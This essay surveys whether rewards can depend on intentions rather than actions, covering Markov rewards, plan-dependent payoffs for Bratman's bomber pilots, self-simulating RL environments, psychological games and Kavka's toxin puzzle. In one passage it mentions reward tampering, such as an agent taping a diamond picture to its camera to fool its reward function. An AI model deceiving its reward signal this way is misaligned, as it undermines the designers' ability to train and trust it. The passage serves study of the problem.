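# Whether Reward Functions Can Depend on an Agent's Intentions Rather Than Its Actions

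## What rewards, policies and intentions are

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens when an agent interacts with its environment. Decision theorists use such numbers to describe what an agent has reason to choose, and computer scientists use them to train machines. In nearly all of this work, the number depends on what the agent does or brings about. An intention is either the state of being settled on doing something or the end for which someone does it. People consider intentions when they praise, blame or punish one another, which raises the question of whether a reward function could depend on them too.

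In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) discuss a wartime case from Michael Bratman. Two pilots each plan to help the war effort by dropping bombs to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. If we describe their choice only as bombing or not bombing, both pilots do the same thing, and the same children die. Yet a court might be more likely to prosecute Terror Bomber for war crimes than Strategic Bomber. A reward function whose only inputs were the bombing and the deaths would give both pilots the same reward. Could a different reward function give them different rewards?

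Whether a reward can depend on intentions involves three questions. The first is whether anyone can define such a reward by writing a rule with intentions among its inputs. The second is whether an agent can respond to it by forming the intention because of the reward. The third is whether anyone can verify the intention, since an agent who wants the reward may have a motive to fake it. An answer to one need not settle the others. A court can have a clear definition of intent and no way to establish it in a particular case. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, about a prize for intending to drink something unpleasant, is hard even though the story includes a mind-reading scanner that can verify the intention.

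### Rewards, histories and policies

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the usual model is the Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes it as follows. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The reward function assigns a number to each state. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. With two diamonds and one rock in the area, the reward is 1, whether the agent pushed the second diamond in to collect it or just to clear a path.

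A *history* is the record of an interaction: what the agent observed, what it did, what it observed next, and so on. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in every situation, including situations that never arise. That last clause matters, as a small decision problem from van Hees and Roy makes clear. An agent can stop at once and receive 40, or it can toss a fair coin. Heads pays 100. Tails brings a further choice between A, which pays 0, and B, which pays 100. A policy has to cover both choices, so there are four. Tossing and then taking A after tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Tossing and then taking B is worth 100. The two policies that begin by stopping are worth 40 each, and they differ only in what the agent would have done after a toss it never makes. (Van Hees and Roy call a policy a "strategy", and keep "plan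 of action" for a rule that leaves out choices which its own earlier steps exclude. Both ways of stopping are then the same plan.)

If the coin lands heads, an agent that would have taken A and an agent that would have taken B produce the same history. Each collects 100, even though one of them would have thrown the money away on tails. The payoff depends only on the history, so what the agents would have done otherwise doesn't affect it.

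The reward function that is standard in reinforcement learning has even fewer inputs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow it to take a state, or a state and an action, or a state, an action and the next state, but never the history. They call this a Markov reward. The value of a policy π is then the expected sum of such rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

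V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all random outcomes.

A Markov reward can single out any chosen policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this by giving +1 whenever the action is the one the policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 otherwise. But Markov rewards cannot express some other patterns of behaviour, even when the task concerns only the agent's actions and not its reasons. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then a policy that breaks the task by going north in some states and east in others must also be optimal, because the reward scores one step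 at a time.

Designers can widen the inputs to a reward function. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences over whole histories. They consider a reward for each further step t equal to the utility it adds, u(h·t) − u(h), where u(h) is the utility of the history h before that step. Such a reward generally requires a complete memory of what has happened, which a bounded agent or observer may not have. Even so, these histories are sequences of observations and actions, with no separate entry for why the agent acted.

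The other option is to define the state more broadly. For an agent operating in the real world, Everitt and colleagues are willing to count the entire universe, as physics conceives it, as the state. The state then includes the agent's own brain or hardware, along with any physical facts that determine what the agent intends. In practice, though, an implemented reward function is typically a computer program that turns some information about the state into a number, and someone has to supply that information. So whether a reward on states already covers intentions seems to depend partly on where one draws the line between agent and environment, and partly on what one can measure.

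### Reward as a signal, payoff as a thing valued

The 100 in the coin example is a *payoff*. The agent knows of it in advance, values it and chooses accordingly. A *reward* in machine learning is a number that an algorithm uses during training to adjust the learner's parameters, so that actions that led to high numbers become more probable. The learner need not value this number or even represent it.

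Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that not only gets a lot of reward but reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task were to get pizza, it would take the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. Turner denies that training by reward must produce such an agent, though he restricts this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. Not everyone accepts the claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Timing also matters because, as *Two notions of a goal* points out, a system with a training cut-off chooses actions only once people deploy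 it, whereas humans keep learning from feedback while they act.

Responding to a reward for an intention could mean different things for an agent that deliberates and one that learns through training. The deliberating agent would have to form the intention because it wants the payoff. The learner would only have to come to have the intention more often as a result of training, which could happen without it knowing about the reward. Something that prevents one kind of response may therefore not prevent the other.

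The goals that rewards express do not have to be the agent's own. Bowling and colleagues treat the agent's goals and a designer's goals as separate cases. In Abel and colleagues' set-up, Alice writes a reward function to get Bob, the learner, to pursue a task she has in mind. When people give the rewards themselves, they do not always follow the standard form. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by MacGlashan and others that such rewards tend to depend on the learner's entire policy, not just on the current state.

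Two accounts of rational choice will matter for agents that deliberate. *Causal decision theory* holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, weighing possible outcomes by what the act would bring about and ignoring what it merely indicates. *Evidential decision theory* holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed, weighing possible outcomes by their ordinary conditional probabilities given that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two isolated players who think exactly alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate.

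### Intentions as plans

Philosophers usually start from three ways we speak of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with its author writing the entry. He intends to complete it by the end of the month, which is a future-directed intention. He is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, which is an intention with which he acts. He is also typing the words intentionally. Most theorists explain the last two through a mental state of intending. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe resist this, and some of them hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it.

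Van Hees and Roy build on Bratman's planning theory, which much work on artificial agents also draws on. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, begins from the observation that people decide in advance what they will do. Sometimes they choose one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. People then use the plan to coordinate their activities over time and with other people's. Plans are usually partial. Someone who has decided to go to Paris next decides to take the train, then chooses the 9.15, and can leave the remaining details for later.

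To play this role, intentions have to meet certain demands. They must be stable, so that an agent who has settled on a course does not keep reconsidering it unless something unforeseen happens. They must also be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, so that the agent could carry out the whole plan if those beliefs were true. And an agent who intends an end must come to intend the means she thinks necessary for it. Bratman originally defended these demands on the pragmatic ground that meeting them helps people get what they want in the long run. Some philosophers think there are no such demands, only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another.

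Intentions differ from desires in that they must be consistent with one another. If Bratman knows he cannot both play basketball and finish his paper today, he can still rationally want to do both, but he cannot rationally intend to do both.

Bratman argues that intentions also differ from predictions about oneself. In his example, he intends to stop at the bookstore on the way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. A person can also expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word without intending to. The bookstore example is controversial because many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Grice's remark that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". Anscombe distinguished intentions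 from predictions by what goes wrong when the action does not follow. If a person has the facts right but fails to do what she intended, she has made a mistake in performance, whereas a failed forecast is a mistake in judgement.

The bookstore example also shows how an intention differs from a policy. The cyclist's policy describes what he does in each situation, which includes riding straight home on an absent-minded evening, even though he intended to stop. Bratman notes that "plan" can refer either to a state of mind or to an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, that we use to describe such states in different people. A policy is an abstract structure of this kind, and a thermostat has one too.

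The two pilots differ in the purpose of their acts, not in what they predict or plan to do later. Both intend to drop bombs and both foresee the deaths, but only Terror Bomber kills the children as a means to his end. A reward for intentions might therefore be either of two things. It might be given to an agent now for being settled on doing something later, whether or not the agent does it. Or it might be given for an act, depending on the purpose behind it.

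### What one can attribute to an artificial agent

None of these terms requires an artificial agent to be conscious. Any program that turns inputs into actions has a policy, and a program can also predict its own behaviour. It is less obvious that a program can have future-directed intentions, but Bratman describes them mainly by their role, which is to persist, rule out options and prompt a search for means. A program could have states with that role whether or not it had experiences.

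AI researchers took up the idea long ago. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces it from Bratman to the belief-desire-intention framework, in which a program stores its beliefs, preferences and commitments separately. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds something similar in language agents, which combine a language model with a larger architecture for observing, reflecting and planning. It calls that architecture familiar from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis inspired by Bratman, defines intention for agents in Markov decision processes without modelling beliefs or states of mind.

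Although a system could have such states, present systems may not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the forms of agency people attribute to them. It also discusses "intentionality", which is easy to confuse with intention but which philosophers use to mean referring to something. A language model's words might refer to things in the world without the model intending anything by them.

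Desires and the intention with which an agent acts are the hardest to attribute, mostly because the evidence is limited. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. Observers can be fairly sure that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A model that only converses is even harder to interpret, because its words are its only behaviour. If it asserts one thing and then the opposite, observers have little evidence of which assertion expresses its belief. A software agent also acts, so observers can at least compare what it says with what it does.

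## How a payoff can depend on a plan as well as on an act

Van Hees and Roy draw a decision problem as a tree whose branches are the agent's actions and the results of chance. Each path from the root to a tip is a completed history h, and an ordinary payoff function assigns it a number u(h).

Bratman's two pilots both take the bombing branch, so both receive the same payoff, u(bomb). A lawmaker could lower that payoff to deter Terror Bomber, but this would deter Strategic Bomber just as much. Van Hees and Roy argue that when payoffs depend only on the act, an ideally rational agent's intentions amount to its plan of action, and can at most settle the agent on one of several equally good plans.

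### Reading the intention off the plan

Bratman distinguishes the pilots by asking what each would do if the facts were different. If the children were far from the munitions plant, Strategic Bomber would still bomb it, because the plant is his target, but Terror Bomber would need a new plan.

Van Hees and Roy build this test into the payoff. They add a chance event at the root of the tree, which determines whether the school is full or empty. If it is full, the agent faces the original choice. If it is empty, the agent chooses whether to bomb anyway. They call the larger tree a counterfactual extension. A plan has to cover both cases, so the two pilots have different plans. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb in either case, and Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if the school is full. The payoff, ρ(h, p), then depends on both the completed history h and the plan p that the agent was following.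 This is a plan-dependent payoff, which they call a "refined payoff function". The two pilots can therefore receive different payoffs for the same history, in which the school is full and the bombs fall.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that a raid is worth 30 to the pilot who flies it, that staying away is worth 0, and that the school is full on nine days out of ten. A conviction for war crimes costs 50, and the court convicts any pilot who bombs the full school on a plan to bomb only when it is full. Van Hees and Roy compute expected values in the usual way, with ρ in place of u:

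Always bomb: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 30

Bomb only when the school is full: 0.9 × (30 − 50) + 0.1 × 0 = −18

Without the court, the second plan would be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, almost as much as the first. Because of the court, a pilot who could fly only under the second plan would do better to stay on the ground.

If the school is full every day, the empty-school branch has probability zero, and both plans always lead to the same bombing and the same deaths. Both plans have an ordinary payoff of 30. Their plan-dependent payoffs are 30 and −20, because the conviction still depends on what the pilot would have done over an empty school.

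This is a small formal change, since an ordinary payoff function is a ρ that gives the same number for every plan that leads to a given history. Van Hees and Roy say that a plan has autonomous consequences when ρ gives it a different number from another plan that coincides with it on a history. The agent does the same things under both plans in that history, and the plans differ only in what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

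Choosing the right chance event is harder. A Strategic Bomber might not bomb if the school were empty, because he would take that as a sign that the plant had closed. The test would then class him with Terror Bomber. A Terror Bomber who thought that even the ruins of an empty school would frighten people would bomb whether or not the school was empty, and the test would class him with Strategic Bomber. Adding a second chance event, for whether the plant is open, could correct the first mistake. But whoever adds it must already know which facts matter to the pilot, and that is close to knowing his intention. Van Hees and Roy concede that the right extension may be hard to find. They also leave open when a refined payoff function can represent an agent's preferences at all. Their method therefore seems to work once someone has described an intention as a pattern of conditional behaviour, but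 it is less clear that every purpose can be described that way.

### Environments that simulate the agent

When an agent is a computer program, an environment can run a copy of it to find out what it would have done in other circumstances. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines environments that do this and reward the agent according to the result. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history so far, μ(h), while an "extended environment" also uses the agent's policy, μ(π, h).

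One of their examples rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. After each action, the environment replaces every reward in the history up to that point with zero and runs the agent's policy on the altered history. The reward is +1 if the policy produces the action the agent took, and −1 otherwise.

Two simple agents, made up for illustration, show how this works. The first always moves left. Past rewards never affect its moves, so it earns +1 every time. The second starts by moving left, repeats any move that has just earned a positive reward, and switches after any other result. Its first move earns +1 because there are no past rewards to affect it. It then moves left again, but on the altered history, where the first move earned nothing, it would have switched to the right, so it gets −1. Next it switches to the right, as it also would have on the altered history, and earns +1. Its rewards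 keep alternating between −1 and +1 and average zero.

Alexander and colleagues call this environment quasi-paradoxical. An agent that works out the rule and starts ignoring rewards on purpose does so because of the rewards, so it is unclear whether it really ignores them. The environment still returns a definite number, because the rule depends on what the policy would output on a particular history and not on the reason for that output. The English instruction is less definite, and Alexander and colleagues wrote two more environments to fit it. In one, "reward" covers only positive rewards. In the other, the agent's tenth action, for example, has to match the tenth action it would have taken in a world where every reward is zero.

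To run a copy, the environment needs access to the program that produces the agent. It creates a copy and trains it on the same experience as the real agent, but with every reward set to zero. This leaves the real agent's memory unchanged. The method works only if copies with the same training act the same way. It can also be slow. For example, one environment rewards an agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse order, which requires training a new copy from scratch at every step.

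Alexander and colleagues ran standard learning algorithms in these environments. The clearest result comes from one called Tempting Button, in which the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing a button earns +1, and leaving it alone earns −1. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The agent gets −1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and +1 if it would not have. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. Over 100,000 steps, all four algorithms averaged below zero, three of them close to −0.5. Each push brings an immediate reward, and an agent that doesn't consider its own hypothetical behaviour cannot connect its losses in the other rooms with its habit of pushing.

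They also tested the algorithms on 25 extended environments and on a version of each with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that acts blindly scores zero on this test. They then added a "reality check" to each algorithm. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever.

| Learning algorithm | Average reward in Tempting Button | Score on the full test | Score with the reality check |
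|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (keeps a table of estimated values for actions) | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN (estimates those values with a neural network) | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C (trains a network to choose actions directly) | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO (does the same with a different update rule) | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The reality check raised all four scores, although it never affects what the agent does on its real history. That history contains only actions the agent took, so the check always passes. The check changes only what a copy of the agent does on an altered history. In the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, a Q-learner's history will, after enough steps, almost certainly contain an action it would not have taken if all the rewards had been zero. From then on, the copy always outputs the agent's first action, and the environment rewards that action with +1. A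 Q-learner can easily learn to repeat it, so it is rewarded for ignoring rewards even though it is learning from them.

These scores are weak evidence of anything like self-knowledge. A crude rule, which takes the first action that has never brought a punishment for the current observation, scored 0.76, more than any of the learning algorithms. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to their environments being unsophisticated. They also warn against ranking the algorithms by these scores, which probably have more to do with default settings. Still, the environments run, which is enough to show that a reward for what an agent would have done can be defined, even in a short computer program.

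A simulation reveals an agent's policy, which may differ from its intention. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore but rides straight home, and a perfect copy of him would do the same. An environment that rewarded him for what the copy did would not reward his intention to stop. Van Hees and Roy avoid this difference by considering only ideal agents, who never fail to carry out a plan through error. For non-ideal agents, a reward for intentions would need separate inputs for what the agent intends and what it does.

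### Payoffs that depend on beliefs about intentions

In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) model games in which each player has an intended strategy and an actual strategy, and payoffs can depend on both. One of their examples is a player who intends to exercise and then doesn't.

This model came from work on games in which payoffs depend on beliefs. In traditional game theory, payoffs depend on what the players do. In 1989 Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological games, where payoffs also depend on the players' beliefs, such as one player's beliefs about what another expects. *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) calls these "interactive beliefs". *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) gives examples of people who might need to be described this way, including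 those who have emotions or care about others' opinions, and those who return good or bad treatment according to the intentions behind it.

The bravery game, from the 1989 paper, shows how such payoffs work. A man has to act boldly or timidly in front of his friends. He would rather be timid, unless he thinks they expect him to be bold, because he doesn't want to disappoint them. Let e be his estimate of how probable they think it is that he will be bold. In the version that Bjorndahl and colleagues give, his payoff is 2 − e for being bold and 3(1 − e) for being timid. If e is 0, timidity gives him 3 and boldness 2. If e is 1, timidity gives him 0 and boldness 1. The two are equal when e is ½. The same timid act is therefore worth 3 to him if he thinks his friends were sure he would be timid, and 0 if he thinks they were sure he would be bold. If he is always timid and his friends know it,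 he has no reason to change, and the same is true if he is always bold.

Bjorndahl and colleagues first describe a case that can be modeled with beliefs alone, without intentions. A student has to answer a yes-or-no question in class and has no idea of the answer. The payoff is 5 for a right answer and −2 for passing. A wrong answer has a payoff of −5 in front of a classmate who doesn't know the answer either, and −15 in front of one who does. The expected payoff of guessing is therefore ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = 0 if the classmate doesn't know the answer and ½ × 5 − ½ × 15 = −5 if the classmate does, so the student should guess only in front of a classmate who doesn't know. The payoff depends on what the classmate believes, but this belief is about a fact, so an ordinary Bayesian game can represent it. Such a game has a list of possible states of the world, and the players have beliefs about which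 state is the actual one.

If a player wants to surprise her opponent, her payoff depends on what he expects her to do. A Bayesian game cannot represent this payoff because its states do not include what the players will do, so nobody in the model can have beliefs about her strategy. Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by making the intended strategy part of the description of the player. Her opponent can then have beliefs about what she intends, and her actual strategy can still differ from the intended one.

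A set of intentions is in equilibrium, on their definition, if no player would do better by departing from her own when everyone knows what everyone intends. Some games have no such set. Suppose a player has two possible acts and earns 1 for an act that her opponent thought had no chance of happening, and 0 otherwise. If he knows what she intends, she always does better by doing the other act. Her payoff is well defined, but there is no intention she would carry out.

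In ordinary finite games, an equilibrium always exists if players can randomise. When payoffs also depend on what players expect of each other, an equilibrium may not exist even with randomising. In one example, a player prefers act A if her opponent thinks there is any chance that she will choose B, and prefers B if he is certain that she will choose A. In equilibrium he must anticipate her plan correctly, but A is then her best act if she plans to leave B any chance, and B is her best act if she plans to choose A for certain.

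In the bravery game and the surprise game, intentions affect the payoff only through what other people believe about them. A man whose friends wrongly expect courage gets the payoff that goes with their expectation. Psychological games are therefore a natural model of reputation and embarrassment, but a reward for being thought to have an intention is different from a reward for having it. The general model by Bjorndahl and colleagues covers both, since it also lets payoffs depend directly on players' intentions.

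### Whether people answer intentions or outcomes

Economists disagree about whether people respond to one another's intentions. In the inequity-aversion models of Fehr and Schmidt and of Bolton and Ockenfels, people care about how much each person ends up with, and intentions make no difference. In Rabin's 1993 theory of fairness, people repay good intentions with kindness and bad ones with harm. Judging someone's intentions requires a view of what that person believed her act would do, so theories like Rabin's need payoffs that depend on beliefs.

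In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) test the two accounts against each other with a two-person game. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, which the experimenter triples. B can then reward A by transferring up to 18 points, or punish A by giving up as many as 6, each of which reduces A's total by three. If A takes 6, A has 18 and B has 6. B can then give up 3 points, which leaves A with 9 and B with 3. If A instead gives 6, A has 6 and B has 30, and a reward of 12 would leave them with 18 each.

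In one version of the experiment, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine A's move. Falk and colleagues matched the odds to what people had done in an earlier run of the game, so that B would not be reacting to unfair dice. For example, there was a 24% chance that A would give 6, a 13% chance that A would do nothing and a 7% chance that A would take 6. Falk and colleagues showed the same figures to the B players whose partners chose freely, so that both groups would have similar expectations. Every B player stated in advance how she would respond to each possible move.

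When the dice decided, 30% of the B players neither rewarded nor punished anything, but none behaved fully selfishly when A decided. Of the B players responding to A's decisions, 40% both rewarded kind moves and punished unkind ones, 21% only rewarded, and 15% only punished. Outcomes also mattered, since B players on average still responded weakly to moves made by the dice. Falk and colleagues conclude that theories based only on outcomes and theories based only on intentions, like Rabin's, are both incomplete. A model that combines the two fitted their data best, though two of the three authors had devised it.

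Several earlier experimenters had found little or no sign that intentions matter when people repay kindness. Falk and colleagues suggest some reasons. In most of those studies, the first player could be more or less generous but could not do harm, which may have made the intentions hard to notice. In some, a reward also increased the total amount of money, so people may have given it for that reason alone. In the 2008 game, a reward only moves points from one player to the other. Falk and colleagues credit a referee with pointing out a possible weakness in asking for responses in advance. If people get angry about a random loss only once it has happened to them, the method would exaggerate the effect of intentions.

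The experiment also concerns a fairly coarse kind of intention, since B learns whether A chose the move but not why. A might give 6 points out of generosity, or because the gift turns into 18 points and B may return some of them. Criminal lawyers draw finer distinctions. As Falk and colleagues note, the American Model Penal Code separates acts done purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. In those terms, Terror Bomber kills the children purposely and Strategic Bomber kills them knowingly.

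### Whether an intention is just another state variable

A sceptic could reply that making a payoff depend on a plan doesn't require a new kind of payoff. An intention is a fact about the agent, and a designer can include any fact among the inputs to an ordinary reward function.

One argument for the sceptic comes from work on rewards that depend on beliefs. Everitt and colleagues wanted to stop an agent from deceiving its own reward function, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. One proposal, from Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which are something like a mental state, instead of its raw observations. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state summarises what the agent has observed and done, so it cannot contain more information than that history. If the belief b is a function of the history h, b = f(h), then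 any reward R(b) equals R(f(h)), which is a reward on histories. So a history-based reward can capture every task that a belief-based reward can.

Everitt and colleagues note that a reward defined on histories can depend on whether an agent has followed a particular deterministic policy so far, and can end as soon as the agent departs from that policy. In one of their grids, the agent would receive the reward only if it moved one step up, moved one step to the right and then stopped.

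The sceptic cannot extend this reduction to intentions, because intentions are not a function of the history. If two agents make the same choices in every situation that comes up but would choose differently in others, they leave the same history, so any reward on histories must give them the same value. For example, every ordinary reward gives the same number to the pilots whose target is next to a school that is always full, while the plan-dependent payoff gave them 30 and −20.

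Even for beliefs, the reduction holds only if f stays the same, because two agents with different predictive models can draw different conclusions from the same history. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which one model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on these numbers would encourage opposite behaviour in the two agents.

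The sceptic might then ask to observe the pilots for longer. If the school is empty on one day in ten, a long enough record will include a day when Terror Bomber turns back, and a reward based on that record can differ between the pilots. This is a fair reply, so the reduction fails only for situations that do not arise before the reward is due.

Alexander and colleagues prove that a deterministic agent and its reality-checked version interact identically with every ordinary environment. The two differ only on histories that contain an action the agent would never take, and neither can produce such a history. A reward function that depends only on histories, however long, therefore cannot reward them differently. An extended environment can, and Alexander and colleagues describe one that punishes an agent if its copy appears to freeze on an impossible history.

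The sceptic's last option is to widen the state to include the agent's own program or brain, as Everitt and colleagues allow. A reward on such states can depend on intentions, but the change affects how we compare policies. A Markov decision process, as they describe it, assumes that the agent can freely select its actions, and we normally compare policies by what each would earn from the same starting state. If the state includes the agent's whole policy, two different policies can't start from the same state. The extended environments make the dependence on the policy explicit by listing it separately, in μ(π, h). We can still call an intention a state variable, but one that the history doesn't record and that the agent can alter by changing its mind.

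The two pilots have already made their plans when they decide. If forming a plan is itself one of the agent's moves, there is a bigger difficulty than writing down the payoff. Van Hees and Roy prove that, with some payoffs, such an agent cannot both maximise its payoff and keep its intentions consistent.

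## The toxin puzzle and the limits on which intentions can be formed

To earn a reward for an intention she doesn't yet have, a person must form the intention because of the reward. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which this seems impossible, even though the reward is large and the intended act is easy.

An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would cause her a day of pain but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and she has no doubt that it works. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money. If the scanner finds the intention, she will be paid by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and she can then change her mind.

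At first she expects to take the money and leave the toxin alone. But if she still expects this at midnight, she won't intend to drink. She then resigns herself to a day of illness, which is worth it for a million dollars, until she notices that drinking can't be necessary, because by the afternoon the money will already be in her account or not, whatever she does then. So she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow. But someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka remarks, she intends to intend to. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and repeats to herself that she will drink the toxin.

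Suppose the prize M is worth 100 to her and the illness has a disutility of c = 10. Intending to drink the toxin and then not drinking it would be worth 100, intending and then drinking would be worth 100 − 10 = 90, and failing to form the intention is worth 0. Drinking would still leave her better off than failing to form the intention, so fear of the illness isn't what stops her. She would gladly drink the toxin if the billionaire paid her for drinking it. He asks only that she intend to drink it, yet she seems unable to form that intention.

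### Why the prize seems out of reach

One can set out the difficulty as an argument:

1. To win the prize, the agent only has to intend at midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon.
2. When the afternoon comes, she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to, so if she is rational she will not drink it.
3. At midnight she foresees this.
4. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that she expects not to do.
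5. So a rational agent cannot have the intention at midnight, and cannot win the prize.

The woman in the story considers several ways to form the intention, and Kavka blocks each one. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a reason to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink, sign a contract to give everything she owns to her least favorite political party unless she drinks, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would make premise 2 false, but her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms rule them out. The terms also rule out forgetting the relevant facts, which would make premise 3 false, and hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention so that she wouldn't have to reason her way to it.

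She also looks for evidence that previous winners all drank the toxin. This might persuade her that she must drink it to get the money, as in Newcomb's problem, where a prize depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. But her nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has received the offer before.

A person who took pride in never breaking a promise to herself might still win, since her pride would give her a reason to drink. Kavka stipulates that this woman has no such pride. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, turns the stipulation into a rule that the billionaire pays only if, at midnight, the agent is convinced that she will have no reason to drink.

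### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The puzzle came out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier paper on nuclear threats, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The paper describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. Yet if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people.

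Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives four conditions for it. First, the agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence. Second, the intention would very probably prevent it. Third, the offence and the threatened harm are both very large, and the threatened harm is roughly equal to the offence or smaller. Fourth, if the offence took place, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. Kavka concedes that few real situations meet all four conditions, because a bluff is usually enough. David Lewis, who sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, also warns against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

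Kavka argues that deterrent intentions are an exception to the widely held view that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Usually an intention matters only because of the act it leads to, so it makes sense to judge the two alike. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which come from having the intention, whether or not anyone carries it out. If it works, the occasion for carrying it out never arises. When such effects are beneficial, they are *autonomous benefits*. Examples include preventing a war by a sincere threat and winning the billionaire's prize.

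So the agent ought to form the intention, but Kavka argues that he can't do so while remaining both rational and moral. He isn't moral unless he treats the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and if he treats them as conclusive but is still disposed to retaliate, he isn't rational. He can pledge to himself that he will retaliate, but that is only *trying* to form the intention. A vengeful person, who wants to punish offenders whatever the harm to others, could form it without this difficulty.

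Kavka traces the conflict to the fact that an intention is both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act. Usually both acts serve the agent's aims, or neither does. But a small country may deter an invasion by being disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. Forming that disposition serves the country's aims, but acting on it would not.

The toxin puzzle involves the same conflict without the slaughter, and the intention it requires is unconditional. The nation intends to retaliate only if its rival attacks, and can hope that this never happens, but the afternoon for drinking the toxin will come whatever the woman does.

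### Whether intending requires expecting

Premise 4 depends on how intending to do something is related to expecting to do it. On the strong view, anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold versions of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in its favour that people ordinarily express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief. Velleman goes further and identifies the intention with a belief. Clark disagrees with Velleman in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, arguing that a belief always accompanies the intention but is not even part of it.

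On the weak view, which Bratman holds, a person cannot intend to do something while believing they won't do it, but they need not believe that they will. His absent-minded cyclist can therefore intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will.

Both views support premise 4. A woman who believes she won't drink fails the weak test, and if her beliefs are consistent, she fails the strong one too. The views differ on people who are unsure whether they will drink.

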